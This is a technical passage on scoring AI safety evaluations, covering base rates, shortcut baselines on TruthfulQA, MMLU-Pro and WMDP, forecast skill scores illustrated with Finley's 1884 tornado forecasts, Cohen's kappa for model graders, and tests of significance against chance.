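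Such a detector could still be useful, because a reviewer who read only the flagged samples would find 90 of the 100 vulnerabilities while reading about a tenth of the code. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes and how much harm a missed vulnerability would cause.

The 1-in-1,000 rate is only an illustration, and the false-alarm rate may also change in use. AWS designed its safe samples to mislead models and discarded those that models classified easily. Ordinary safe code should cause fewer false alarms, so precision in use could be better than the table suggests. Readers can calculate precision for any setting if a developer reports recall and specificity separately, ideally with an estimate of the base rate where the detector will run.

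Refusal tests have a similar gap between the test and its use. In January 2026, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on the proportion of tests passed or failed. They propose weighting each failure rate by how common that kind of request is:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

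As an illustration, they combined Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on the AIR 2024 benchmark with the prevalence of each kind of request in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of their four published results do not match their formula, so the table gives both the published and recalculated results, as cases per 100,000 requests.

| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per 100,000 | Calibrated frequency, recalculated | Calibrated frequency, as published |
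|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 140 | 7 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 790 | 153 | 1,150 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5,930 | 901 | 120 |

The published figure for violence can't be right, because it exceeds the number of requests in that category. The correction puts sexual content first instead of violence. It does not affect Yu and colleagues' main argument, since the refusal rates all lie between 80% and 98% while the recalculated frequencies differ by a factor of about 800.

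The "requests" column is also a baseline, since it is the score of a model that never refuses. The calculation assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts in the same category, which may not hold if the test prompts are more extreme. It also weights all complied-with requests equally, however harmful the replies.

### Answering from the options alone

Even when a multiple-choice test spreads the correct answers evenly over the k positions, a guesser can score above 1/k by using surface cues in the options. A shortcut baseline is the score a guesser can reach from these cues without using the question.

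TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, is the best-studied case. Its original multiple-choice version pairs one correct answer with four or five incorrect ones, so guessing scores roughly 17% to 20%. The researchers first wrote the answers as references for grading free-text replies, and many were paraphrases of one another. If two options mean the same thing, neither can be the single correct one. For example, if the options include "You will catch a cold", "You get a cold" and "Nothing in particular happens", a reader can guess the last one without knowing the question.

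*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree using rules of this kind could in theory reach 79.6% with the question hidden. The version Turner built, in which a language model applied the rules, got about two thirds right.

The benchmark's creators responded with a version that has only two options per question, matched in format and length where possible. Lin, Chua and Evans (2025) argued in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that earlier results were probably still valid. If the extra options had revealed the correct answer, capable models should have done better on the original version, but nearly all did better with two options.

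This comparison can detect only heavy use of shortcuts, because the chance level differs between the versions. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 68% with five options and 80% with two. If a shortcut doubled its success on the items it didn't know, from 20% to 40%, the model would still score only 76% on the original five-option version. It would score higher on the original only if the shortcut solved more than half of those items.

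The two-option version has its own cues. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a simple statistical classifier that labels each answer true or false from six features, including its length, its hedging and whether it opens with a negation. A negation opens 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones. The classifier is right 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, went further by training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without ever seeing the question. They trained it on a benchmark's training items where these existed, and otherwise on half of the test items, and always scored it on items it had not seen. It reached 83% on the two-option TruthfulQA and did well above chance on several general benchmarks:

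| Benchmark | Chance level | Trained on the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro was meant to be a harder successor to MMLU, with ten options per question instead of four. The extra wrong options, which a language model wrote, lowered the chance level from 25% to 10%, but the score a model can get from the options alone, without seeing the question, rose slightly. Comparing the two tests only by chance level (1/k for k options) would therefore miss that this shortcut works about as well on MMLU-Pro as on MMLU.

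The six-feature classifier has no knowledge of the world, so its 68.9% comes entirely from style. A language model, however, can also recognise that a statement is false without knowing which question it answers, and many TruthfulQA options are full sentences that are true or false on their own. Part of the 83% may therefore reflect the knowledge that TruthfulQA is supposed to test.

Removing the items that most reveal their answers helps, at least against the cues that someone has checked for. *Judging by the Cover* cut the two-option TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476, which lowered its classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. The ranking of 14 open-weight models changed little (rank correlation 0.915). But a set filtered against one method can still be vulnerable to another. GoldenSwag is a subset of the HellaSwag benchmark, selected partly because prompted models were less able to answer it without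 the question. When Chandak and colleagues trained their model on the options, it reached 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

### WMDP without the questions

The same problem affects tests of hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. To check whether the knowledge was missing, they used the four-option biology questions in WMDP, and found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%.

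They also gave three existing models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 items. If they had been guessing independently, this would have happened on about one item in 64, or 20 items in all. O'Brien and colleagues set these 405 aside as open to shortcuts and kept the other 868 as a "robust" set. Their own models then scored as follows:

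| Training data | All items | 405 shortcut items | 868 robust items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The strongly filtered model scores 39.9%, six points below the longest-option rule, which involves no biology. Comparing the model only with the 25% chance level would suggest that it still has a fair amount of knowledge about dangerous biology.

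On the robust items, the strongly filtered model scored 34.7%, which reduces its lead over chance from 15 points to 10. Even the 25% baseline is slightly too low for these items. After removing the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly without seeing the question text, those models still scored about 34%, 29% and 27% on the robust items from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to each one. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version, so most of their remaining lead on the multiple-choice version probably came from the format.

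The choice of baseline changes the estimate of the unfiltered model's knowledge by a factor of about three. The formula for chance-adjusted accuracy still applies if h, the model's accuracy on items it doesn't know, replaces 1/k. At 52.8% accuracy, the model knows an estimated 37% of the answers if h is the chance level of 25%, and 13% if h is the longest-option score of 46%. These figures are better read as a range, because the model may not follow the longest-option rule on every item it doesn't know.

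The effect of a baseline that is too low depends on what the test measures. It makes a model seem more dangerous than it is on a test of hazardous knowledge, and safer than it is on a test of truthfulness.

The filtering may remove some reasonable tests of knowledge among the 405 items, because a model that knows ordinary biology can rule out an option that misstates it even without seeing the question. The models might also have memorised the benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3 70B partly because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP's release, and it had the highest score of the three models.

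### Whether a model can know the majority class

Some readers may find the majority-class baseline unfair because it uses information the model doesn't have. Nobody tells a model that 95% of the transcripts in a test are safe, so it could hardly choose "safe" every time on that basis.

Like the chance level, the baseline describes the test, so it is the same whether or not the model has information about the class shares. A model can also reach it by accident if it favours one label. Llama-3.1-8B could flag about 560 of the 571 R-Judge records without information that most of them are unsafe. With the same recall and specificity, it would be 95% accurate on a test with 950 unsafe and 50 safe records, and 9% accurate on one with 50 unsafe and 950 safe records. Only a comparison with the baseline shows that the 95% is due almost entirely to the mix of items.

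The objection doesn't apply to many detectors, because a classifier learns the class shares from its training data, and a developer who sets its threshold on labelled examples can see those shares.

The objection is right that a score below the majority-class baseline doesn't prove a lack of ability, as the working detector shows. A model that only matches a shortcut baseline may also know the subject well because, as Chandak and colleagues point out, a model that can see the question doesn't necessarily use shortcuts.

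Testing the model without the options can help separate the two explanations. Chandak and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B on difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The model scored much higher when it could choose from a list. In 85% of the cases where the multiple-choice and free-text results disagreed, the model was right with the options and wrong without them. Ordinary guessing explains some of these cases, and shortcuts or working backwards from the options may explain others.

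## Skill scores and chance-corrected agreement

The strongly filtered model from the WMDP biology test scored 39.9%, which is above the 25% expected from guessing and below the 46% from always choosing the longest option. A skill score puts such comparisons on one scale by dividing the lead over a baseline by the largest lead possible:

skill score = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

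A skill score is 0 for a system that only matches the baseline and 1 for a perfect one. Negative values mean the system did worse than the baseline, and can fall far below −1. Chance-adjusted accuracy is the special case where the baseline is 1/k. The filtered model's skill is 0.20 against guessing and −0.11 against the longest-option rule, so readers need to know the baseline to interpret a skill score.

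A skill score depends on the raw measure as much as on the baseline. On R-Judge, o3-mini's F1 of 0.702 gives a skill score of 0.04 against always answering "unsafe", while its balanced accuracy of 0.76 gives a skill score of 0.52 against any constant answer.

The formula comes from weather forecasting, where some conditions are much easier to predict than others. According to JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, the usual baselines are random chance, the long-term average and persistence (forecasting no change). *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* describes skill as the gain in accuracy over the baseline, divided by the gain a perfect forecast would bring.

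### Finley's tornado forecasts

In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. For 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, he had stated twice a day whether conditions favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results for March to May into one table:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
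|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's forecasts were right on 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 occasions, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%, by forecasting "no tornado" every time. Against that constant forecast, Finley's skill is

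(2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752) = −44 / 51 = −0.86.

The 44 is the number of false alarms minus the number of hits. In general, the skill of a yes/no forecast against a constant "no" is (hits − false alarms) / events. Finley, like the working detector, scores below the constant "no" because most of the warnings were wrong.

Yet Finley's forecasts were clearly informative. Tornadoes followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and only 0.9% of his other forecasts. Gilbert calculated that a forecaster who issued the same number of warnings (100) at random would get 100 × 51 / 2,803, or 1.8, hits. He attributed Finley's hits beyond that number to "skill in inference".

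### Correcting for chance

The **Heidke score** applies Gilbert's reasoning to both kinds of forecast. A random forecaster who issues 100 warnings can expect 1.8 hits and 2,653.8 correct negatives, for a total of 2,655.6 correct forecasts (94.7%). With this as the baseline, Finley's score is

(2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6) = 52.4 / 147.4 = 0.36.

Finley made 95 errors, 36% fewer than the random forecaster's 147.4. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle published this formula in 1888, almost 40 years before Heidke, but didn't think much of it. He objected that Finley had averaged two very different kinds of prediction, and wrote that removing chance from such percentages "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

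The logician C. S. Peirce took a different approach in 1884. He imagined that an infallible method makes a share i of the forecasts and that a random method makes the rest, forecasting a tornado with probability r. The hit rate, or share of tornadoes forecast, is then i + (1 − i)r. The false-alarm rate, or share of tornado-free occasions with a warning, is (1 − i)r. Subtracting one from the other leaves i, which is the **Peirce score**:

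hit rate − false-alarm rate = 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.52.

Finley did as well as a forecaster who is certain to be right on 52% of occasions and, on the other 48%, forecasts a tornado at random about 5% of the time.

The **Matthews correlation** is the ordinary correlation coefficient between forecasts and outcomes when "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0:

(28 × 2,680 − 72 × 23) / √(100 × 2,703 × 51 × 2,752) = 0.38.

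Doolittle proposed its square, 0.142 for Finley, in 1885.

Researchers in several fields later rediscovered these scores, so the same quantity can appear under different names:

- The Peirce score is also the true skill statistic, the Hanssen–Kuipers discriminant and, in medicine, Youden's J. It equals recall + specificity − 1, or twice the balanced accuracy minus one. That is the skill score for balanced accuracy with a baseline of 0.5.
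- The Heidke score for a two-by-two table equals Cohen's kappa, which researchers use to measure agreement between two labellers.
- The Matthews correlation for a two-by-two table is also the phi coefficient.

The next table adds the working detector from the 1,000 transcripts and JWGFVR's invented year of rain forecasts, which has 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correct negatives. Some of the scores for these two are calculated from the counts.

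| | Finley | Working detector | Rain forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of the event | 1.8% | 5.0% | 28.8% |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 92.0% | 83.3% |
| Accuracy of always "no" | 98.2% | 95.0% | 71.2% |
| Skill against always "no" | −0.86 | −0.60 | 0.42 |
| Heidke score (kappa) | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Peirce score | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Accuracy ranks the three in the reverse order of every skill score. The rain forecasts have the lowest accuracy and the most skill, because rain is common enough that a constant forecast does poorly.

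### Why the scores disagree

Finley's skill is negative against the constant forecast and positive on the other three scores. The signs differ because the scores weight errors differently. Accuracy counts a missed tornado and a false alarm as equally bad, although most people in a tornado's path would consider a miss worse.

Suppose instead that a miss carries a penalty of L, a false alarm a penalty of 1, and a correct forecast none. Never warning has a total penalty of 51L, because it misses all 51 tornadoes. Always warning has a total of 2,752, and Finley's forecasts have a total of 23L + 72. Finley's total is lower than that of never warning if L is above 72/28, or about 2.6, and lower than that of always warning if L is below 2,680/23, or about 117, so his forecasts are better than both when L is between those values. For the working detector, the range is 2 to 44.5.

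Such a range exists only if hits times correct negatives exceeds false alarms times misses. The Heidke, Peirce and Matthews scores are positive under the same condition, so a positive score means that the forecasts beat both constant answers for some ratio of costs, though not necessarily the one a particular user faces. The top of Finley's range is 45 times the bottom. That multiple is the odds ratio, which Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, recommends as a further measure of skill.

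The three positive scores differ in size because they divide the same quantity, 28 × 2,680 − 72 × 23 = 73,384, by different numbers:

| Score | Divisor | Value for Finley | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce | Events × non-events | 140,352 | 0.52 |
| Matthews | Square root of the product of all four row and column totals | 194,775 | 0.38 |
| Heidke | Average of (events × "no" forecasts) and ("yes" forecasts × non-events) | 206,527 | 0.36 |

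If Finley had forecast as many tornadoes as occurred, the three divisors would be equal and so would the scores, but he forecast 100 and observers recorded 51. Stephenson thinks the most likely reason for the gap is the sparse network of observers, which would mean some of the 72 false alarms were real tornadoes that nobody reported. EUMeTrain's *Contingency table scoring for more than two forecast categories* also attributes the difference between the Peirce and Heidke scores to the denominator alone, even with more than two categories. Stephenson reports Finley's Heidke score as 0.365, but his own table gives 0.355, which agrees with Murphy.

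False alarms also affect the scores differently. Suppose Finley had issued 144 false alarms instead of 72, with the same 28 hits. The share of his warnings that came true would fall from 28% to 16%. His Heidke score would drop from 0.36 to 0.23, but his Peirce score would only drop from 0.52 to 0.50. When events are rare, the false-alarm rate is so small that the Peirce score is close to the hit rate, as CAWCR's *Finley Tornados* points out. The Peirce score is therefore a poor choice for a rare event if false alarms take up scarce reviewer time.

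The Matthews coefficient is the geometric mean of the Peirce score and a similar difference calculated from the forecasts, 28/100 − 23/2,703 = 0.27. A detector gets a high value only if it finds most of the unsafe items and raises few false alarms.

### Equitability

A measure is equitable if random forecasts and constant forecasts all receive the same expected score, usually zero. Gandin and Murphy introduced the term in a 1992 paper. Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010) explain in *Equitability Revisited* that the original definition also requires the score to be a weighted sum of the table's cells, with weights that depend on nothing in the table except the base rate.

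Here is how four procedures that ignore the weather would do on Finley's 2,803 occasions:

| Procedure | Expected accuracy | Skill against always "no" | Peirce score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no tornado" | 98.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 random tornado forecasts | 94.7% | −1.9 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 50.0% | −26.5 | 0 |
| Always "tornado" | 1.8% | −53.0 | 0 |

None of these procedures has any skill, yet accuracy ranks some above others, as does any skill score that rescales accuracy against one constant answer. The Peirce score gives them all zero because someone who warns at random at rate q has an expected hit rate and an expected false-alarm rate of q, whatever the base rate. Stephenson cites Gandin and Murphy's proof that it is the only linear score for yes/no forecasts with this property. The Heidke score also gives both constant forecasts zero, but its weights depend on how often the forecaster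 says "yes", so it does not fully meet the original definition of equitability. Hogan and colleagues show that the "equitable threat score" does not meet it either, despite its name.

Equitability matters because people adapt to the score used to judge them. Stephenson works through a case in which Finley flips a coin every time he is about to forecast a tornado and says "no tornado" if it lands tails. This leaves roughly 14 hits and 37 false alarms. The coin adds no information about the weather, but accuracy rises from 96.6% to 97.4%, and skill against the constant forecast improves from −0.86 to −0.45. The Peirce score, however, halves from 0.52 to 0.26. Similarly, a developer who chose between two versions of a safety detector by accuracy could pick the version that discards half of the warnings.

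### The Brier skill score for probabilities

Many detectors produce a probability instead of a yes or no. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a perfect forecaster gets 0. The general formula then becomes

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the baseline).

The baseline is normally a forecaster who always states the base rate. If a share o of the items is unsafe, always stating the probability q gives a Brier score of o(1 − o) + (q − o)². This is lowest when q equals o. On the 1,000 transcripts, with o at 5%, the results are:

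| Stated probability that a transcript is unsafe | Brier score | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for all | 0.048 | 0 |
| 0% for all | 0.050 | −0.05 |
| 50% for all | 0.250 | −4.26 |
| Working detector: 33.3% if flagged, 2.2% if not | 0.040 | 0.17 |
| Working detector: 100% if flagged, 0% if not | 0.080 | −0.68 |

A forecaster who says that nothing is ever unsafe gets a Brier score of 0.05 here, which looks excellent on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two rows describe the same detector with the same flags, but its skill is positive when the stated probabilities match how often flagged and unflagged transcripts are unsafe, and negative when the stated probabilities are 1 and 0. The positive skill score, 0.17, equals the square of the detector's Matthews correlation, as it always does when a detector has two possible outputs and their probabilities match the observed rates.

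The three constant probabilities in the table get different scores, so the Brier skill score isn't equitable. As Jolliffe and Stephenson point out, no proper score is. A proper score is one on which forecasters do best on average by stating the probabilities they believe, so when the true rate is 5%, someone who says 5% must score better than someone who says 50%.

The baseline usually uses the test's own base rate, which nobody knows in advance. H. H. Clayton objected to this in 1889 and wanted forecasters compared with historical frequencies. Murphy agrees that using the test's own rate underestimates skill, because it gives forecasters no credit for recognising that the current period differs from the past. The score also needs a lot of data when events are rare, according to JWGFVR.

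### Agreement between graders

In published safety evaluations, models grade many of the responses. To check a grader, researchers compare its labels with a person's and often report the percentage that match. This raw agreement has the same weakness as accuracy, because a grader that gives every response the most common label can match the person most of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

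kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often the two labellers would agree if each kept its own label frequencies but assigned labels at random. For two labels, kappa is the Heidke score with the person's labels in place of the observed weather. A grader that always gives the same label gets a kappa of 0.

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) reports a pilot run on 30 June 2026 that shows why the correction is needed. Reynolds wrote 18 test items about confusing instructions, such as commands that appear inside quoted text. Three small open models answered every item, and Reynolds labelled all 54 responses. One of the three models, GLM-4.7-Flash, then graded the same responses. The table compares the model's labels with Reynolds's. The fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

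| What the label describes | Agreement | Constant grader | Skill against constant grader | Kappa | Less common labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0 of 11 partial successes |
| Policy compliance | 88.9% | 85.2% | 0.25 | 0.45 | 3 of 7 violations |
| Safety risk | 72.2% | 79.6% | −0.36 | 0.14 | 0 of 11 |
| Type of risk | 83.3% | 81.5% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 1 of 10 |
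| Refusal | 98.1% | 96.3% | 0.50 | 0.79 | 2 of 2 |
| Cause of failure | 77.8% | 66.7% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 6 of 18 |

On safety risk, the model grader agreed with Reynolds on 39 of 54 responses, fewer than the 43 it would have matched by calling every response free of risk. It matched his label on none of the 11 responses he considered risky, which are the ones a safety evaluation most needs to find.

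Kappa is still slightly positive for safety risk, and in every row it is higher than the skill against the constant grader. Kappa can never be lower than this skill, because labelling at random is not expected to agree with the person more often than always giving the person's most common label. A positive kappa is therefore a weaker result than beating the constant grader.

The published kappa of 0.14 also implies that the grader gave at least four of the 11 missed responses a third label, perhaps a different level of risk. With only two possible labels, these counts would give a kappa of −0.12. The grader apparently flagged a problem in some of the responses, but never classified it as Reynolds did.

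The pilot is very small, with 54 responses from 18 items. The uncertainty range for the safety-risk kappa runs from −0.09 to 0.33, so the grader could be no better than one that always gives the same label. The grader also assessed 18 of its own responses, and its prompt included the behaviour that Reynolds expected for each item, which probably made the task easier. One person wrote the items and supplied all the reference labels.

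Reynolds repeated the grading with two other models, and ran all three with and without showing them the expected behaviour. When shown it, Mistral 7B agreed with him on policy compliance 72.2% of the time, well below the constant grader's 85.2%. But it caught five of the seven violations, two more than GLM-4.7-Flash, which had agreed with him 88.9% of the time. Like the working detector, Mistral 7B made more errors overall but found more of the cases that matter. A simple rule-based check gave high priority to 11 responses, including all seven violations.

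A grader can also beat the constant grader without recognising every label. Mistral Small 24B reached 77.8% agreement on task success, a skill of 0.33. It did well on the more common labels but never used "partial success", so it missed all 11 partial successes.

### The objection that kappa penalises rare classes

Critics of kappa point out that it can be low even when two labellers almost always agree, simply because one label is rare. Take a grader that gives the right label to 90% of unsafe responses and 90% of safe ones, and test it on three sets of 1,000 responses:

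| | 500 unsafe | 50 unsafe | 10 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Peirce score | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 90% | 32% | 8% |

The grader is equally accurate in all three columns, but kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.14. Reynolds's pilot also had a kappa of 0.14 for safety risk, so kappa alone can't distinguish its grader, which matched none of the 11 risky responses, from this one, which finds nine out of ten.

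The objection is sound for comparisons between test sets. A developer can't use kappa to show that a grader got worse if the share of unsafe responses also changed. But the low value also reflects a real drop in precision. With ten unsafe responses in 1,000, 99 of the grader's 108 flags are wrong. Kappa helps readers judge how far to trust the labels on that particular set, while recall and specificity describe the grader itself.

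One remedy is to report recall for each label, along with the number of responses used to calculate it. These counts matter because the high kappa for refusals in Reynolds's pilot is based on only two refusals. If the grader had missed one of them, kappa would have dropped from 0.79 to 0.48.

Another option, which Wang and colleagues also recommend, is to publish the full table of counts. According to Murphy, the meteorologist Wladimir Köppen thought in 1893 that it was almost as impossible to put a single number on the worth of a forecast as on the worth of a person or a nation, and he recommended tables instead. For two labels, the full table takes only four numbers, which seems reasonable to include in a 200-page report.

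Other coefficients can also help, but each has a weakness. The Peirce score stays at 0.80 in all three columns, so it doesn't show the fall in precision. The odds ratio is also constant, at 81, but Stephenson warns that it becomes unreliable when a cell has fewer than about five cases and unusable when a cell is empty.

Researchers can also fix expected agreement at 1/k, or 50% for two labels, regardless of how often each label occurs. This gives 0.80 in every column too. But on the set with ten unsafe responses, a grader that never flags anything would get 0.98. A fixed chance level works better when researchers design the test themselves and know what guessing would achieve. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) used a fixed chance level to measure whether ten models agree with themselves. Each model produced something on request, such as an example of a concept,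 and later judged whether its own output met the request. Some adjusted scores were well below zero, meaning the model rejected its own output more often than chance would predict.

Correcting for chance cannot fix poor reference labels. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models which agreed with themselves more often were also more likely to repeat physician-confirmed medical mistakes. Similarly, a high kappa between a grader and one person shows only that they label the responses similarly, and both may make the same errors.

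### Choosing a score

The best score depends on the type of result and what the reader will use it for. Every score omits some information, so the last column lists what a report should give with it.

| Result | Suitable score | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Chance-adjusted accuracy, or skill against a shortcut baseline if someone has measured one | The baseline's raw score |
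| Yes/no detector that will run at a different base rate | Peirce score or balanced accuracy | Recall, specificity and precision at the expected base rate |
| Yes/no detector where both kinds of error cost the same | Skill in accuracy against the best constant answer | The base rate in the test and in use |
| F1 for the unsafe class | Skill against always answering "unsafe" | Specificity |
| Model grader compared with human labels | Cohen's kappa | Agreement of a constant grader, and recall and counts for each label |
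| Stated probabilities | Brier skill score | The base rate used for the baseline |

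## When a result differs from chance

A skill score slightly above 0 can be due to luck, because a guesser's score varies around the chance level. To judge a result, researchers calculate how often a guesser would do at least as well.

### How much a guesser's score varies

Suppose a guesser answers n items independently and has probability p of being right on each. The number of right answers then follows a binomial distribution, in which the probability of getting exactly x right is

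P(x) = C(n, x) pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ.

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x items out of n. The average is np, and the standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, is √(np(1 − p)).

A guesser answering 100 four-option items gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of √18.75, or about 4.3, so a score of 21 or 29 is not unusual. The binomial test gives the probability that a guesser would score at least as high as the observed result. That probability is 6.9% for a score of 32 and 4.5% for a score of 33. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of mistaking a guesser for something better, so 33 is the lowest score at which they would reject guessing.

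The bar falls towards the chance level as the test gets longer:

| Items | Lowest score that rejects guessing, two options | Lowest score that rejects guessing, four options |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 (75%) | 9 (45%) |
| 50 | 32 (64%) | 19 (38%) |
| 100 | 59 (59%) | 33 (33%) |
| 500 | 269 (53.8%) | 142 (28.4%) |
| 1,000 | 527 (52.7%) | 274 (27.4%) |

For long tests, the accuracy needed to exceed chance at the 5% level is about p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is chance accuracy and n is the number of items. Halving the gap between this threshold and chance therefore takes four times as many items. A stricter significance level raises the threshold. *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*, a study of brain recordings, reports that accuracy on 200 two-option items must exceed 56% at the 5% level, 58% at the 1% level and 61% at the 0.1% level.

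When a score is close to the significance threshold, one answer can determine whether it differs significantly from chance. *CamSpokenNLI* (2026) uses 114 three-option items to test whether models can tell how two statements in Cameroon Pidgin English or Camfranglais relate to each other. A model needs 47 correct answers to score significantly above chance. Guessing would produce a score at least that high 4.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% for a score of 46 or higher.

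Rejecting uniform guessing doesn't rule out any other baseline. With both statements visible, the Camfranglais models got 52, 51 and 55 items right in three runs, each enough to reject uniform guessing. With the first statement hidden, they got 60, 49 and 52. The models clearly beat chance, but there is no sign that they used the first statement.

Comparing a model with a constant answer takes a slightly different calculation, because both are scored on the same items and often agree. The calculation uses only the items where they disagree. The working detector from the earlier example disagrees with the silent one on the 90 transcripts it flags, and is correct on 30 of them. If the two were equally accurate, the working detector would be correct on 45 of the 90 on average, and on 30 or fewer only about 0.1% of the time. Its lower accuracy is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

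### Related items and repeated runs

The binomial calculation assumes that each answer is an independent guess. This is true for someone who rolls a die for every item, even if the items are similar. But a language model that doesn't know an answer may respond the same way to every version of the question, and so get whole groups of items right or wrong together.

In the extreme case, a test of 100 four-option items consists of 20 questions, each worded in five ways, and the model gets either all five versions of a question right or all five wrong. The test then gives only 20 independent results, so the lowest score that rejects chance is 45% instead of 33%.

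Real tests fall somewhere in between. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors. A standard error is an estimate of how much a score would vary if the test were repeated with new questions. The clustered version also takes into account how far the scores within each group rise and fall together. Miller, who works at Anthropic, compared the two versions on results from the company's models:

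| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered standard error divided by the plain one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 |

A standard error 3.05 times as large means that DROP's 9,622 questions give about as precise a score as 1,000 unrelated ones.

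Running a model several times on the same question creates the same problem. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*, Gabay, Maoz and colleagues (2025) asked each question five times with each of two prompts. Guessing would score 28% on their multiple-choice questions. LLaMA 3 8B scored 31.0%, which they describe as not significantly above chance.

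Whether that is right depends on whether each answer or each question counts as an item. The published percentages imply about 170 multiple-choice questions, and therefore about 1,700 answers per model. If all 1,700 answers were independent guesses, the threshold would be about 29.8%, and LLaMA would exceed it. If there were only 170 independent guesses, the threshold would be about 33.7%, and LLaMA would fall short. The correct threshold lies between these, depending on how often the model repeats its answers across runs. Miller's solution is to average the runs of each question first, then calculate the standard error across questions. Extra runs make each question's average more reliable, but they can't replace extra questions.

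### The best of several tries

Evaluators often test several prompts or settings and report the highest score. Even if the model is only guessing, the best of ten scores will usually be above the chance level. In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno (2024) therefore compare the best score from t prompts with the maximum random baseline, which is the average score of the best of t random guessers.

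Let F(x) be the probability that one guesser gets at most x items right. All t guessers get at most x right with probability F(x)ᵗ, so the best of them gets exactly x right with probability F(x)ᵗ − F(x − 1)ᵗ. The baseline is the sum of each x times its probability, divided by n.

Correcting for the number of tries matters most for small tests. With 100 two-option items and ten tries, the correction raises the baseline from 50% to 57.5%. With 1,000 items, raising it that far would take more than 10,000 tries.

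The maximum random baseline is an average, so random guessing will often exceed it. For ten tries on 100 four-option items, the baseline is 31.8%. The usual threshold for a single try is 33 correct answers, but the best of ten random guessers has a 37% chance of reaching it. To keep the false-positive risk below 5%, the best score would have to be at least 38.

Yauney and Mimno tested six language models with about 7 billion parameters each, compressed to save memory, on 16 tasks with at most 200 items each. The prompts contained one, two or four solved examples, for a total of 288 results (6 × 16 × 3). For each result, they tried up to 200 choices of examples and kept the best score.

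| Best score | Results |
|---|---|
| Not above the ordinary chance level | 33 |
| Above the chance level but not the maximum random baseline | 56 |
| Above both | 199 |

Of the 255 results that beat the ordinary chance level, 56 (22%) did no better than the best of an equal number of random guessers. Four of the 16 tasks account for 44 of the 56. Without compression, the share was 16%. The models tested were small ones from 2023 and 2024. Stronger models would beat chance more easily on the same tasks, but the method applies to any model whose best score is close to chance.

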